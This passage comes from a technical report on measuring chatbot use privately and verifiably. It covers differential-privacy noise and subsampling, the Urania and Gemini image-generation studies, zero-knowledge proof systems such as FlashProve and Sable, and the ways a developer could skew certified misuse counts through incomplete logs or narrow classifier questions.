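With 300 flagged conversations in a million, the standard deviation is 12% of the count, which is tolerable for most purposes. With 30 in 100,000, the standard deviation is larger than the count itself, and the published count has a 15% chance of being zero or negative. A developer could solve this by counting over a longer period or choosing a larger ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation would be 1.4 conversations.

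The privacy budget has to cover everything the developer publishes from the same records. If the developer splits a budget of 0.04 equally between ten questions that can all apply to the same conversation, the standard deviation for each answer rises to about 354, which is larger than even the count of 300 cases. If each conversation can belong to only one of ten categories, every count can use the full budget, because adding a conversation changes only one count.

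The amount of noise needed also depends on whether the guarantee protects a conversation or a person. Someone with 50 flagged conversations could change the count by 50, so hiding that person would take 50 times as much noise as hiding one conversation. The developer could count at most five conversations per person, which would bring the standard deviation of the noise down to about 177. But flagged cybersecurity work tends to cluster in a few accounts, so this cap could remove much of what the count is meant to measure.

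Lagzdin and Ramage say Recorder's guarantee protects a user, with ε = 1. Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload separately, so the guarantee presumably covers a whole user only if the user's phone contributes one upload to the count.

Noise also builds up when several organisations each add their own. If 200 banks each sent a total containing noise with a standard deviation of 35, the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of about 500. A single program that combined the exact counts inside a TEE would need to add noise only once.

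### Urania and the image-generation study

Google has also applied differential privacy to cluster summaries. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups conversations with a noisy version of k-means and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each summary from the most common keywords alone. The model doesn't receive the conversations at that stage, so it can't quote them.

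Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The topic coverage score fell from 0.723 at the loosest private setting to 0.078 at the strictest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5, the sum of its separate privacy budgets.

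*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports a test of whether an attacker could tell if a particular conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania, the paper's framework, and 0.58 against the non-private version, where 0.5 is random guessing. The difference is small, but Urania's mathematical guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

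Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIP* that systems that discover their own categories miss those too small to pass the privacy threshold. They use a model to suggest which categories might be missing.

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to live traffic in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a study of Nano Banana, Google's image-generation models. They used Urania to analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026, sorting the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and measuring 21 features, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object from a picture. The published statistics together had a privacy budget of at most 0.04, with δ = 0 and one conversation as the protected unit.

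If all 2.1 million conversations had gone straight into a single count with that budget, the noise would have had a standard deviation of 35. But the study used Poisson subsampling, in which each conversation enters the sample independently with some probability *q*. This adds protection because an attacker can't be sure that a given conversation was in the sample at all. If the calculation on the sample has a budget of ε₀, the budget for the whole population is:

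ε = ln(1 + *q*(e^ε₀ − 1))

If *q* were 1%, ε₀ could be 1.6 and ε would still be below 0.04. A single count from the sample would need noise with a standard deviation of less than one conversation. Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe their sample as a small fraction of total use, so the noise they added may have been much smaller than an ε of 0.04 would require without sampling.

Sampling adds its own error, though. If 3,000 of a service's 10 million conversations are flagged, a 1% sample would contain about 30 of them, with a sampling error of about 18%. Counting all 10 million with ε = 0.04 would give an error of about 1%. For one rare category, a full count is therefore much more precise at the same level of privacy.

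The study's privacy rules also prevented people from checking the model's labels against the conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore treat the results as a rough guide to directions and rankings. Unchecked labels are a bigger problem for a misuse share, where false positives can outnumber real cases, than for a share of cake pictures.

### What zero-knowledge proofs would add

A TEE protects a count only if the chip maker is honest and the hardware has no serious flaws, but a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on either. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover writes the calculation as a set of equations, commits to the intermediate values and answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The person checking the proof learns that the calculation was correct without seeing the private inputs.

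A developer could use this to prove that a particular classifier, applied to the sessions behind a published root, gave the published total. Anyone could check the proof later without using the developer's machines. The developer would also have to prove that the noise came from randomness it couldn't choose.

Producing such proofs for language models still takes a lot of computation, but less than it used to. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI verification, notes that proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, and that researchers have been reducing this overhead over the past two years.

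Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which can prove the output of a model with 400 billion parameters while hiding its weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary use in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system, which can handle longer texts but isn't zero-knowledge.

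| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Text covered | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Time to prove | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Overhead | 70–95 times ordinary use | 41–50 times ordinary use |
| Proof size | About 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |

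By default, FlashProve checks one output token, which is enough for a classifier that answers yes or no. But many coding sessions are much longer than 1,024 tokens, and the conversation would also need to stay hidden. Sable can cover longer sessions, but its proofs reveal some values from the calculation, so it isn't suitable for private chats as it stands.

Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proving the labels for a million sessions of this length would cost $64,000 and use about 36 graphics chips for a month. Proving them for a random sample of 11,000 sessions would cost about $700, compared with about $275,000 for expert labels on a sample of the same size. A zero-knowledge version would presumably cost more, but computing costs are no longer the main obstacle for a sample.

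A faster approach is to commit to the whole calculation and reveal only selected parts for checking. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. But the checker sees some of the model's weights and internal activations, so this method would also need extra protection for private conversations.

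Proof systems may also change the classifier slightly. Sable needs exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas language models normally use rounded decimals. In a test, its converted version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's next token at 86.3% of positions. Yes-or-no labels would probably change less often, but even a small change matters when the category is rare. The developer would therefore have to measure the converted classifier's error rates separately.

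### What a valid proof leaves open

An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a stated program ran on stated data, but it can't establish that the data were complete or genuine. Suppose a classifier would flag 50,000 of a million sessions. If the developer leaves out 20,000 of the flagged sessions before publishing the root, the share falls from 5% to 3.1%, and the proof is still valid. If the developer instead adds a million invented harmless sessions, the share falls to 2.5%. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent fake inputs.

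A commitment makes an auditor's tests with planted sessions harder to evade. The developer must publish the root before learning which sessions the auditor planted, then prove that each of them is in the log.

Even if the log is complete, the category can also be misleading. A developer could ask its classifier whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, or whether the user has openly admitted to planning a crime. The same log might give 5% for the first question and 0.01% for the second, each with a valid proof. Publishing the classifier's prompt would let readers see which question the developer asked, but the certified total would still include the classifier's mistakes.
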